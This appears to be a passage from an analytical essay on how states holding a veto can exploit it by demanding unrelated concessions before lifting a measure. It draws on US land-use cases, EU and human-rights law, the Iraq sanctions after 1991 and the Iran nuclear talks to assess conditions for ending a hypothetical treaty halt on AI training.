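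In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the county had charged a Californian $23,420 for road improvements before he could put a prefabricated house on his land. The amount came from a schedule that the county had enacted for everyone. All nine justices agreed that a legislature's conditions had no special exemption, though they left open how closely a general fee must match the effects of each building. The building cases and the UN case would therefore lead to different results if the drafters of a halt treaty wrote a trade concession into the list of conditions. The closed-list rule from the UN case would allow the concession because it was on the list, while the rule from the building cases would still require a connection between trade and the harm from dangerous AI.

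In these cases, courts protect citizens against officials. No court has that authority over the United States and China, so the reasoning applies to a halt but the remedy does not. The reasoning also works only if everyone agrees on what the restriction is for. California had said that it wanted to protect the view, but states might join a halt for different reasons, some from fear of losing control of AI and others from fear of losing a race.

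### An improper purpose, and a duty not to exploit the veto

The European Court of Justice can annul an EU measure for misuse of powers, a ground that concerns why the authority acted. In *Fedesa* (1990), makers of livestock hormones challenged a ban on using them. The Court required objective, relevant and consistent evidence indicating that the authority had acted exclusively or mainly to achieve an end other than the stated one, or to evade a procedure that the treaty laid down for the case. The hormone makers could not provide such evidence.

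The test concerns the main purpose, so an authority with mixed motives can pass. A government that had real doubts about safety and also wanted a tariff cut would not be misusing its vote. Challengers seldom succeed, since few officials record their improper motives. An EU official named Giuffrida did succeed in 1976, when the Court annulled an appointment at the Council of Ministers because the Council had held a recruitment competition solely to give the post to a particular person.

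The purpose of a measure can also change while it lasts, which is the chief worry with a halt. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court but enforces a similar ban on ulterior purposes, faced this in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). The Georgian authorities had detained a former prime minister on reasonable suspicion of crimes. Some months later, officials took him from his cell at night and pressed him for information about another prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts. The judges found, by nine votes to eight, that getting this information had become the main purpose of his detention. Similarly, states could impose a halt out of honest fear, and one of them could later prolong it to get something unrelated to that fear.

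Nobody reviews Security Council vetoes this way. White reports and disputes the orthodox view that each member votes by sovereign right and no one can challenge the validity of a negative vote. He suspects that "good faith" and "veto" may not belong in the same sentence, but argues that a veto must at least be compatible with the UN's purposes. He thinks the Macedonian veto was not compatible with them, and neither was China's 1997 veto of military observers for Guatemala, which China thought too friendly to Taiwan. He has similar doubts about an American threat in 2002 to veto the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia unless peacekeepers got immunity from the International Criminal Court. The United States wanted to protect its own personnel, which had little to do with peace in Bosnia. It obtained a resolution granting the immunity for a renewable twelve months.

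The legal scholar Devika Hovell would go further. As Peters explains in *Power, Procedures, and Periphery*, Hovell sees the Council as a fiduciary, a body that holds power on behalf of others, as a trustee manages money for a child. On this view, its permanent members owe a duty of non-exploitation, and they breach it if they cast a veto out of self-interest rather than to maintain peace. This view has some support in the UN's origins. In 1945, the governments that sponsored the Charter declared that nobody should assume the permanent members would use their veto "wilfully to obstruct" the Council.

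Peters finds the argument persuasive but acknowledges that it conflicts with how the members behave. They have cast self-interested vetoes throughout the Council's history, and a more conservative reading of the Charter lets them pursue their interests by any legal means. It is hard to infer that the members have a duty they have ignored for eighty years. The argument would be stronger for a new treaty whose parties accepted the duty in writing. A state bound by that duty could not justify a demand for tariff cuts by pointing out that the treaty gave it a vote.

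Under a milder procedure, in place since 2022, the General Assembly asks a member to explain each veto after casting it. This puts reasons on record, although a state that practises disguised linkage will have prepared a reason to give.

### Seven demands

To compare the approaches, suppose a treaty caps training to keep AI under human control. It says the cap will rise once alignment methods work on advanced systems, controls on misuse and proliferation are in place, and inspectors can monitor large training runs. A state with blocking power then refuses to raise the cap until it gets one of the following.

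| Demand | On the closed list? | Connected to the harm? | Proper main purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection access | Yes | Yes, if no wider than monitoring needs | Usually, but not if the aim is to spy |
| Action on chip smuggling | Yes | Yes | Usually, but not if the aim is to weaken a rival |
| Relief from chip export controls | No | Disputed | Doubtful |
| A share of AI benefits | No | Only if the harm includes unequal gains | Only if sharing is one of the treaty's aims |
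| Compensation for idle data centres | No | No | No |
| Tariff cuts | No | No | No |
| A statement on Taiwan | No | Very weakly | No |

These answers are judgements about an imaginary treaty, and some could change with its details. Inspection access passes the closed-list test only because the drafters thought to list it. If they had listed only progress on alignment, and someone later found a way to hide large training runs, a state that asked for new inspections would fail the test by adding a condition, even though it would be right to ask and would pass the other two tests. The main weakness of a closed list in a field that changes as fast as AI is that it rules out legitimate demands the drafters didn't foresee.

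With chip smuggling, it is the purpose test that gives the wrong result. Smuggled chips could let a group train above the cap unnoticed, so a crackdown addresses the danger and is on the list. But the government asking for it may mainly want to keep a rival's companies short of hardware, and a court applying the EU test might then reject a demand that would make everyone safer. For an AI halt, it seems better to ignore the motive and accept the demand if meeting it would reduce the danger.

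Relief from export controls is the hardest case. Suppose the United States leads in AI and restricts China's access to advanced chips, and China will not agree to raise the cap until the restrictions are lifted. China could argue that a higher cap is of little use to a country without the chips to reach it, and that a widening gap would tempt one side to rush and the other to act desperately. Americans could reply that more chips in more places would make dangerous training harder to monitor. Both arguments concern the danger, but they support opposite conclusions. If the states imposed the halt only to keep AI under human control, China would have to show that lifting the restrictions would, on balance, make control easier. If they also imposed it to end a race, the demand is plainly related, though it may still be unwise.

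Compensation for idle data centres is a fair thing to want, but it fails every test. The owners lost money because their government kept its promise. However, their loss came from the halt and not from the danger, and paying them would make no future training run safer. If the parties had agreed on compensation when the halt began, a state could insist on payment because it was promised, without needing to connect it to safety. A demand for a share of AI benefits is similar, except that some governments would see the concentration of those benefits in one country as a danger in itself.

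Demands about tariffs or Taiwan seem clearly unrelated, and they are also realistic. Besides China's two vetoes, Leebron mentions that the United States opposed China's entry into the world trade system for years, partly because China's membership would have prevented the United States from linking Taiwan and human rights to trade.

### When the conditions are broad

If the imaginary treaty also included the broader conditions that Scher and colleagues mention, on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability, a state could find a place on the list for every demand that had failed:

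- A tariff cut would save jobs in export industries before AI destroyed jobs elsewhere.
- A statement on Taiwan would lower the risk of war.
- Chip sales and a share of AI benefits would spread power more evenly.
- Compensation for idle data centres could pay to retrain workers.

None of these arguments is silly. Leebron remarked that someone could argue a connection between trade and what seemed to be any other subject, and unemployment and instability are at least as easy to connect to other subjects. Under the 1948 opinion, a member may consider anything it can reasonably and in good faith connect with a listed condition. With conditions this broad, even a formally closed list would exclude very little.

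Requiring a connection to the harm also excludes little now, because the treaty defines the harm so broadly. *Dolan*'s rule about proportion still helps. If AI threatened ten million jobs in a country and a tariff cut would protect 20,000, the cut would address 0.2 per cent of the problem, and a government could hardly justify holding up the lifting decision for it. A state would find such a demand much harder to defend if it had to produce these figures itself than if other states had to disprove the connection. No state could produce such figures for a statement on Taiwan, because nobody can say how much a few sentences would reduce the risk of war.

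Another problem with a condition such as geopolitical stability is that the blocking state can keep it from being met. A government that wanted a statement on Taiwan could send warships around the island and then cite the resulting instability as a reason to continue the halt. Technical conditions are harder to manipulate this way, although a state could obstruct inspectors and then complain that monitoring did not work.

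Drafters need not leave the broad conditions out. Many people would sincerely object to resuming if it threw millions out of work, and under a treaty with only technical conditions, that objection would be illegitimate. A better test of a government that raises it is whether anything other than its demand would satisfy it. In *Nollan*, a lower roof and a viewing spot would both have protected the view, and a commission that cared about the view should have accepted either. A government worried about jobs should likewise accept a retraining fund that protected as many workers as a cut in the car tariff would. If it will accept only the tariff cut, it probably wants the cut for reasons other than jobs.

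## Sanctions on Iraq: conditions beyond disarmament

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with it. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out within seven months, but most of the ban lasted until May 2003. For nearly all of that time the Council had a written list of what Iraq had to do before it could freely sell oil again, but American officials repeatedly told Iraq that doing those things would not be enough.

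An AI halt would differ from these sanctions because its parties would be restraining themselves rather than a country they distrusted. But the decision to lift the sanctions had the same weakness as the decision to end the halt in the MIRI draft, because any member with a veto could block it.

### Two bans with different conditions

The list is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the terms of the ceasefire. The Council adopted it on April 3, 1991, by twelve votes to one, with Cuba opposed and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. It covered:

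- the border with Kuwait, which Iraq had to respect (paragraphs 2 to 4);
- chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, which Iraq had to give up under inspection and long-term monitoring (8 to 13);
- the return of Kuwaiti property (15);
- compensation for the invasion, which Iraq would pay from its oil revenue, and the servicing of its foreign debt (16 to 19);
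- help in finding missing Kuwaitis and other foreigners (30);
- a promise not to support terrorism (32).

Paragraph 22 tied the ban on Iraqi exports to only a few of these conditions. The ban would end once the Council had approved a compensation programme and agreed "that Iraq has completed all actions" in the weapons paragraphs. Paragraph 22 does not mention missing people, stolen property or terrorism.

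Paragraph 21 dealt with the ban on selling goods to Iraq, which exempted food and medicine. The Council promised only to review the ban every sixty days and decide whether to reduce or lift it, in light of the "policies and practices" of Iraq's government and its compliance with all relevant resolutions. This promise was much looser, because the Council could keep the ban even if it found that Iraq had obeyed every resolution. In principle, Iraq could also have disarmed and regained the right to sell oil, yet still been unable to buy much with the money.

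Paragraph 28 makes the contrast less clear. In it, the Council agreed to review the export ban and the arms embargo regularly, taking into account Iraq's compliance with the whole resolution and "general progress towards the control of armaments in the region". Iraq could not make its neighbours disarm. A government that wanted wider conditions for lifting the export ban could have cited this paragraph, although agreeing to review a decision does not obviously add a condition for carrying it out.

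### Who had to agree

Under the paragraph, the export ban would end only "upon Council agreement" that Iraq had disarmed. Any permanent member could prevent that agreement, so each had a reverse veto. Inspectors could report that the work was complete, but their report bound nobody. If the ban had ended simply when Iraq completed its disarmament, Iraq could have declared the work finished and looked for a buyer who accepted that claim. The Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group, misquotes the paragraph as ending the ban this way in *Myth*, its timeline of American statements.

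American officials had this default in mind before the Council adopted the resolution. In February 1991, one told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the Council's resolutions on Iraq stayed binding "unless the council itself repeals them". The administration planned to ask the Council to keep some sanctions until the coalition was satisfied that it had restored peace and security. Officials increasingly took this condition to mean that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had to leave office.

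By early 1995 the permanent members disagreed openly about the two paragraphs. According to Graham-Brown, Russia, France and China thought Iraq was close to meeting paragraph 22, while the United States and Britain wanted it to comply with all relevant resolutions before they would ease either ban. These might include resolution 688, which demanded an end to the repression of Iraqi civilians but gave no precise criteria for compliance. France argued that Iraq had to satisfy only resolutions under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter on threats to peace, and that 688 was not one of them. France and Russia also had financial interests in easing the sanctions. Both were already discussing terms for exploring Iraqi oil fields, and Iraq owed Russia a great deal of money.

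### What Washington asked for

Less than seven weeks after the Council adopted resolution 687, President Bush (1991) gave two different conditions for lifting sanctions in *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany*. He said that the United States would be willing to lift them only if Iraq complied with every provision of the UN resolutions. When a reporter asked whether they could end with Saddam still in office, he replied that his view "at this juncture" was that they should stay "as long as Saddam Hussein is in power".

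Two days later his Secretary of State, James Baker, took the harder position before Congress. Fletcher and Theodoulou noted in *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long* (1991) that this went beyond the terms of the ceasefire resolution. The energy newsletter MEES reported in *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991) that Britain took the same position. An American official repeated it on a trip to the Gulf the following February.

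Bill Clinton seemed to soften the policy in January 1993, a week before he took office. He said he believed in "death-bed conversions" and that Saddam only had to change his behaviour. After criticism in the press, he announced the next day that his policy was no different from Bush's.

Secretary of State Albright (1997) stated the policy most clearly in *Policy Speech on Iraq*, delivered at Georgetown University on March 26. She rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. In her view, Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions, which it could do only by complying with every resolution. She then said the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful". In effect, she set a condition and predicted that Iraq would not meet it under Saddam. A new government could open the way to a change in American policy,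 though she also wanted that government to respect human rights, renounce terrorism and limit its military ambitions.

Iraq protested to the Council the next day. In his *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, Ambassador Nizar Hamdoon quoted paragraph 22 and accused the United States of exploiting the Council's enforcement powers to "settle accounts with Iraq". He was right that paragraph 22 made disarmament, not peaceful intentions, the test for lifting the export ban. But he ignored paragraph 21, which allowed the Council to consider almost any conduct by Iraq's government in deciding whether to let other countries sell to Iraq. He also could not claim that the Council had agreed that disarmament was complete, and instead cited Albright's remark that the inspectors' progress had at times been stunning.

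When Iraq expelled American inspectors in November 1997, President Clinton said the expulsion had ensured that sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he [Saddam Hussein] lasts". His national security adviser, Sandy Berger, said compliance was necessary for lifting the sanctions but might not be sufficient.

The following February, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a new agreement on inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals* reported that the administration would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept this agreement. State Department spokesman James Rubin said Iraq had to comply with all relevant resolutions, including the demand to account for 600 missing Kuwaitis. When reporters asked when sanctions might end, he called it "a truly hypothetical question".

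Some American statements suggested that sanctions relief was possible. In December 1997 Clinton said that Saddam was "dead wrong" if he thought the United States would never vote to lift sanctions. In November 1998 Rubin said that Washington was prepared to see an adjustment if Iraq complied and demonstrated peaceful intentions. An Iraqi official could have found evidence that compliance would bring relief, but more evidence that it would not.

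### The case for keeping the sanctions

The United States had good reasons to distrust Iraq. Resolution 687 gave the country fifteen days to declare its weapons, but four years later it was still hiding much of what it had done. In 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the manager of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, which led to major revelations about biological weapons. If the Council had lifted the export ban early that year, as Russia and France were inclined to do, it would have certified a false declaration.

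The inspectors also never certified that Iraq had finished disarming. Albright reported in 1997 that their chief, Rolf Ekeus, thought it highly likely that Iraq still had working Scud missiles. He was probably wrong, since investigators found no militarily significant stocks of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. But Iraq had given him little reason to assume it had disarmed.

Iraq had accepted the terms on missing people and stolen property as part of the ceasefire, so a government that insisted on them was holding Iraq to real obligations. If that government made a mistake, it was in tying the export ban to those terms, when the ban had its own conditions.

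Duelfer (2010), who became deputy head of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the main inspection body, in 1993, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal that nobody really believed Saddam would keep complying once sanctions ended. Duelfer also did not think the Council would agree to reimpose them, because too many members would by then have a stake in Iraqi oil. If he was right, lifting sanctions was nearly irreversible, so it made sense to be careful.

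UN officials later objected that the Council had planned for this. The chief inspector, Demetrius Perricos, pointed out in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons* that the Council's resolutions provided for open-ended monitoring after sanctions, so Saddam would not have been free to do as he liked. That is a fair answer as long as Iraq let the monitors in. If it had expelled them, the Council would have had to agree on new sanctions, as Duelfer feared.

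How unrelated the American demands were depends on which danger the sanctions addressed. If the danger was that Iraq might attack its neighbours again or build weapons of mass destruction, the demands divide roughly as follows.

| Demand | Place in the resolutions | Related to the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament and monitoring | 687, and a condition in paragraph 22 | Yes |
| Recognition of the border | 687 | Yes |
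| Return of Kuwaiti weapons | 687 | Yes |
| An end to support for terrorism | 687 | Yes |
| An account of missing Kuwaitis | 687 | Arguable |
| An end to repression | 688 | Arguable |
| Saddam's removal | None | Arguable |
| Return of Kuwaiti civilian property | 687 | No |
| Servicing of foreign debt | 687 | No |

Accounting for missing Kuwaitis would not have reduced Iraq's ability to attack anyone, but refusing to do so could be a sign of its intentions. The demand for Saddam's removal is harder to classify. It fails a closed-list test because no resolution contained it, but Saddam had started two wars and used poison gas, and a different government might well have been less dangerous. The resolution did require Iraq to keep up its debt payments, but those payments had no bearing on the danger it posed.

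None of these demands resembles the car tariff in the hypothetical AI halt. The United States was not asking for money or a trade concession, and it seems to have turned down the chance to do so. Duelfer writes that throughout the 1990s, senior Iraqis asked him to tell the White House that they would do almost anything if Washington would talk to them, including cooperating against fundamentalists and helping with the Middle East peace process. Washington never responded directly.

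A government that wanted to trade its consent would presumably have said what it wanted in return. In the bargaining model, the United States was like a state B that would lose more from lifting a halt than A could ever offer it. The Iraqi case is therefore strong evidence that a veto holder can prolong a measure by insisting on conditions that the measure's founding text does not contain, but much weaker evidence that it will trade its vote for favours.

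### Iraq's reasons to cooperate

A government has less reason to meet a condition if it doubts that doing so will bring relief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values relief from sanctions at 100 and puts the harm from full disclosure at 30. It should disclose only if it thinks the chance of relief is above 30 per cent, and each official statement that disarmament will not be enough lowers its estimate. If relief depends on the leader's removal, he personally gains nothing from it. Saddam's position was much like this.

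Disclosure could also reduce Iraq's chance of relief, because every admission proved that an earlier declaration had been false. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that new revelations made the Council unlikely to lift sanctions, but so did continued denial.

The best evidence of what Iraqi leaders thought comes from their own recordings, which coalition forces captured in 2003. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter that draws on them, finds that Saddam and his advisers made fewer concessions as they came to believe that no amount of compliance would end sanctions. In a meeting in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given the Americans everything, "the missiles, and the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons", and received "not even a piece of bread". He was exaggerating, since Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons and was still concealing its past work.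 But he was speaking privately to advisers, so his disappointment was probably real.

The chapter also compares eight episodes between 1981 and 2003. It rates how believable and severe the threats against Iraq were in each, and how believable it was that compliance would bring relief.

| Period | Did Iraq make concessions? | Severity of the threat | Credibility of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | No | Low | Low |
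| 1991 | Yes | High | High |
| 1991–93 | Yes | High | Medium |
| 1994 | No | High | Low |
| 1995 | Yes | Medium | Medium |
| 1996–98 | No | Medium | Low |
| 2002 | Yes | High | Low |
| 2003 | No | Higher | Lower |

The severity of the threat explains the pattern poorly. Iraq made concessions under a severe threat in 1991 but not in 1994, and under a medium one in 1995 but not in the next three years. The credibility of sanctions relief fits every episode except 2002, when Iraq, which no longer had a weapons programme to give up, readmitted inspectors as the United States prepared for war.

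There are only eight episodes, however, and all the ratings come from a single study. The concessions of 1995 have an obvious cause besides hope of relief, since Kamil had defected and Iraq had to assume he would reveal what he knew. The August 1991 recording also does not fit well with the rating for that period. If Saddam already thought that concessions achieved nothing, it is unclear why Iraq kept making them.

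The American statements also came too late to have started Iraq's concealment. In spring 1991, Kamil told an official preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to write only about activities that were already known. The declaration was due in April, a month before Bush and Baker said that sanctions would outlast compliance. Iraq probably began the concealment for other reasons, such as fear of another attack or a wish to continue some weapons work, though the statements could have discouraged it from abandoning the deception later.

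There are other explanations for Iraq's later resistance. Braut-Hegghammer stresses that Saddam struggled to control his officials, some of whom were afraid to make disclosures even with permission. Duelfer thinks Saddam learned early that the likely penalty for delaying inspectors was only more sanctions and limited air strikes. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that after 1998 American demands had become too large for Saddam to meet, because inspectors wanted access to his personal security apparatus and the United States openly sought his overthrow.

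The effect of the shifting conditions is clearest between 1996 and 1998. Until 1998, according to Duelfer, Saddam still hoped that relations with Washington would improve. In July of that year Russia asked the Council to declare that Iraq had met its nuclear obligations, arguing that closing the weapons files one at a time would give Iraq a motive to cooperate on the rest. The United States insisted that Iraq meet every requirement first, and the attempt failed. Iraq suspended cooperation with inspectors within a week and ended it on October 31. Russia's failure was not the only cause, since Iraq had threatened to act before the vote and also saw that Clinton was politically weak. But Iraq had been offered nothing for partial compliance, and its leaders had come to doubt that even full compliance would gain them anything.

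### A partial repair, and the end of sanctions

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British bombing. A year later the Council tried to bring them back by defining what Iraq had to do and offering earlier relief from sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* reproduces the resolution, which the Council adopted by eleven votes to none, with Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstaining. New inspectors would list the main disarmament tasks that remained, and what each one required of Iraq had to be "clearly defined and precise". If they reported that Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days, the Council intended to suspend most civilian sanctions.

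A United Nations (1999) press release summarised this as an intention to "suspend and lift" sanctions, but the resolution provided only for suspension, for 120 days at a time, and each extension needed a new decision. Ending the sanctions permanently still required the Council's agreement under resolution 687. A permanent member could have blocked the new inspectors' list of tasks, the financial controls that had to be in place before suspension, the suspension itself or, about three times a year, its renewal. A report that Iraq was not cooperating would end the suspension on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise.

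The short renewals answered Duelfer's worry that the Council would never reimpose sanctions, because sanctions would now return without requiring a vote. This protected the United States but created a risk for Iraq, which would have to readmit inspectors in exchange for relief that any permanent member could stop after four months. "Cooperated in all respects" was undefined, as the Arms Control Association noted, so the members could resume their argument about whether Iraq had done enough. Iraq kept the inspectors out for almost three more years. Duelfer recalls that even in 2002 Saddam was at first unwilling to take them back without an explicit Council commitment to lift sanctions.

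The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and removed Saddam Hussein's government in April. Washington then wanted sanctions lifted quickly so that Iraq could sell oil. For a few weeks Russia objected that inspectors had not yet certified that Iraq was free of banned weapons, as paragraph 22 required. Russia also wanted protection for its companies' contracts under the oil-for-food programme, through which Iraq had been selling oil to buy supplies. That demand came closer to trading a vote for something unrelated than any the United States had made since 1991.

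On May 22, 2003, the Council adopted resolution 1483 by fourteen votes to none, with Syria absent. The resolution ended the civilian trade and financial sanctions, kept restrictions on arms, and gave the oil-for-food programme six months to wind down. Nobody had certified Iraq's disarmament, and most of the missing Kuwaitis had not been found. American officials could argue that, under a new government, neither matter was still a sign of hostile intentions. But the sanctions ended because Saddam Hussein had been removed from power, a condition that Bush had announced in May 1991 and that no resolution contained.

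## Sanctions relief for Iran: demands from outside the nuclear file

The dispute over Iraq concerned one set of UN sanctions that only the Security Council could lift, whereas Iran faced separate sanctions from the Council, the European Union and the United States. Iran also obtained relief, lost it and then bargained to get it back. It had leverage because it could expand its nuclear programme during the talks.

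In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Malley (2022), President Biden's envoy for Iran, described the main limits to the Senate in *The JCPOA Negotiations and United States’ Policy on Iran Moving Forward*. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, which left it about a year from having enough material for a bomb. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its nuclear sanctions, and the United States suspended many of its penalties on foreign companies that did business with Iran. The United States kept its ban on most dealings between Americans and Iran, as well as its sanctions over terrorism and human rights.

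According to Karbassi's *Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022), an American president can waive or end most American sanctions alone, though Congress can try to stop it. No foreign government therefore has the reverse veto over these sanctions that the Council's permanent members have over the UN sanctions.

### Pompeo's twelve demands

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on May 8, 2018. Malley testified that the administration had acknowledged Iran was keeping its commitments. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo argued that Iran had lied about its past weapons work and entered the deal in bad faith. In a speech on May 21, he set out twelve demands for a new agreement. The Iran Primer's *Pompeo Issues Demands for New Iran Deal* reproduces the speech.

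| Subject | Number of demands | Related to the nuclear danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Past weapons work, enrichment and plutonium, access for inspectors | 3 | Yes |
| Ballistic missiles | 1 | Partly, since missiles can carry nuclear warheads |
| Armed groups, Iranian forces abroad and threats to neighbours | 7 | Weakly |
| Detained foreigners | 1 | No |

Pompeo said that Iran's nuclear ambitions "cannot be separated from the overall security picture". His best argument was that Iran had used its income from sanctions relief to pay for wars fought by its allies in the region. If so, lifting nuclear sanctions caused non-nuclear harm, and a government could reasonably want protection against it. But this doesn't show that an Iranian withdrawal from Syria, one of the twelve demands, would make an Iranian bomb less likely.

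The administration also made relief harder for later presidents to grant. Karbassi reports an allegation that it tied new sanctions to Iran's non-nuclear conduct to protect them from reversal. The administration based many of the restored sanctions partly on a 2010 law. To terminate sanctions under that law, a president must certify that Iran has stopped its involvement in terrorism and weapons proliferation. A president can still waive them, but doing so may be politically damaging. A government can therefore write an unrelated condition into the legal basis of a measure, and the condition will remain after that government leaves office.

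Malley told the Senate that the policy had failed. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and by May 2022 it was a few weeks from having enough material for a bomb. Attacks by Iranian-backed militias in Iraq rose by 400 per cent between 2019 and 2020. Malley had an interest in this account because he was defending a return to the deal, but the Europeans also dated Iran's breaches to the year after the American withdrawal. The effect of the length of Pompeo's list is less certain, because Iran had just seen the United States abandon one agreement and might have refused even a short list.

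### Was the 2015 deal too narrow?

Critics of the deal would object to calling Pompeo's demands a hold-up, because they thought the original bargain had left out too much. Pompeo complained that it did nothing about missiles and that some of its limits would expire. Senator James Risch, a Republican, told Malley at a 2022 hearing that the nuclear programme was "only one aspect of its malign behavior". Democrats criticised the deal too. Senator Robert Menendez, who chaired the hearing, had wanted the "longer and stronger" agreement that the Biden administration once promised.

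A wider bargain can be better for both sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran would gain 10 from nuclear sanctions relief and lose 6 from nuclear limits. Iran accepts. If the United States also demands missile limits that would lose Iran another 8, Iran's losses rise to 14 and it refuses. If the United States then adds relief from its other sanctions, worth 9 to Iran, Iran's gains rise to 19 and it accepts again. Adding an issue to the talks is therefore not in itself a sign of extortion, as long as the side that adds it also offers more.

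Pompeo offered Iran more than the 2015 deal had. If Iran met his terms, the United States would end the main parts of all its sanctions, restore diplomatic and trade relations, and let Iran have advanced technology. But his government had already withdrawn the relief that Iran had received for accepting limits on its nuclear program, so Iran could not keep the 2015 deal while it considered his offer. He also offered nothing for meeting the nuclear demands alone.

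Malley preferred to keep the issues apart. He argued that the United States had imposed nuclear sanctions to get nuclear limits, and that it had plenty of other sanctions to use against Iran's other conduct. Every other dispute with Iran would also become more dangerous if Iran had a bomb. This is a good reason to settle the nuclear issue first, but critics have to trust that someone will return to the other disputes later, with less leverage.

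### Russia asks for a guarantee

In March 2022 Russia held up efforts to revive the Iran nuclear deal in order to protect its own trade. After eleven months of talks in Vienna, negotiators had nearly finished working out how the United States and Iran would both return to compliance. Western governments had just imposed severe sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine. On March 5 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov demanded written American guarantees that these sanctions would not harm Russia's cooperation with Iran.

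Russia could obstruct the deal because it was a party to it and would probably receive much of Iran's enriched uranium, as it had in 2015. An Iranian official told Reuters that the Russians had first raised the demand in Vienna two days earlier. The official called it "not constructive" and thought Russia wanted to secure its interests "in other places", according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia links Iran nuclear deal to Ukraine sanctions* (2022).

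Lavrov had described the guarantee in two ways at one press conference, which Interfax's *Russia needs written guarantees from U.S. that sanctions won't hit cooperation* (2022) quotes at length. He asked for protection of the economic ties "embedded in" the nuclear deal, which was a related demand because Russian companies could hardly take Iran's uranium if the United States punished them for it. But he also asked for protection of free and full trade, investment and military-technical cooperation with Iran. That broader guarantee would have exempted such cooperation from the Ukraine sanctions and done nothing to limit Iran's nuclear programme.

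The Iran Primer, a reference site run by the US Institute of Peace, recorded what followed day by day. On March 6 Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the demand "irrelevant". The next day a French official said it would be "just blackmail" unless Russia considered the importance of bringing Iran back into the deal. On March 8 Britain, France and Germany (the E3) asked Russia not to add "extraneous conditions", and Russia reportedly put its demand for a trade exemption in writing. The United States said on March 10 that it did not intend to offer anything new.

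The EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, paused the talks on March 11, when a final text was "essentially ready". He blamed "external factors", which most people took to mean Russia. The E3 (2022) warned the next day that using the talks to get separate assurances could make the deal collapse. Russia's negotiator said that he was unaware of any impasse and that others also needed more time.

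On March 15, ten days after his demand, Lavrov announced that Russia had received written guarantees. They covered the projects envisaged by the nuclear deal. Axios' *Lavrov says Russia received "written guarantees" over Iran deal* (2022) pointed out that he did not mention any guarantee for wider trade. The State Department said it would not punish Russia for taking part in those projects but would give no further assurance. An American spokesperson, quoted by Crisis Group, said the deal would not be an "escape hatch" from the Ukraine sanctions.

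Russia therefore got the part of its demand that concerned the nuclear deal, which the United States had probably never meant to refuse. It may have helped that the original demand was vague, because Lavrov could drop the larger version and still announce a success.

It is less clear why he dropped it. In the bargaining model, a state that would rather keep a measure in place can credibly refuse to lift it, and Russia seemed to be such a state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, later judged that lifting sanctions on Iran was not in Russia's interests, because isolation kept Iran dependent on Moscow and kept Iranian oil off the market. But Russia's refusal would have hurt Iran most, and Russia wanted Iran as a partner. Several Iranian media outlets criticised Russia, though Iran's government avoided doing so in public. Its foreign minister flew to Moscow on the day Lavrov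 announced the guarantees. The American refusal may have mattered just as much.

It is also unclear how much damage the delay did. Britain's chief negotiator said during the pause that Iran and the United States had worked hard to settle their last differences, which suggests that Russia interrupted a deal that was about to close. But Iran and the United States were still arguing over Iran's Revolutionary Guards weeks after Russia received its guarantees.

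### The Revolutionary Guards

In April 2019 the Trump administration put the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations. It was the first time the United States had listed another state's military. The listing meant that anyone who knowingly gave the Guards material support could face up to 20 years in prison. But Karbassi calls the listing largely symbolic, because earlier sanctions already covered the Guards for terrorism, missile work and human rights abuses.

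In 2022 Iran refused to return to the nuclear limits unless the United States removed its listing of the Revolutionary Guards. Davenport (2022), in *Sanctions Dispute Threatens Iran Deal*, called sanctions on the Guards the main remaining obstacle. Here the country under sanctions could link the issues because the United States urgently wanted it to limit its nuclear programme. Iran was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent normally used in weapons, and needed only two or three weeks to make enough for a bomb. Menendez complained that Iran had dragged out the talks and made the United States look like the side that needed a deal more. Iraqi officials had offered Washington favours in the 1990s, but Iraq lacked Iran's advantage because it had no growing programme that it could agree to stop.

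Whether the demand was unrelated depends on which year one treats as the status quo, as with Leebron's doubts about exchange and extortion, though in either case removing the terrorism listing would not have made Iran's uranium any safer. The listing came four years after the deal, which did not require the United States to remove it. Malley called it "unrelated to the JCPOA" at the Senate hearing, according to The Iran Primer's *Malley*. Iran could answer that the listing was part of the pressure campaign that followed the American withdrawal, and that the Biden administration had already agreed to lift other Trump sanctions inconsistent with the deal. On this view, Iran was asking to return to the conditions of early 2018.

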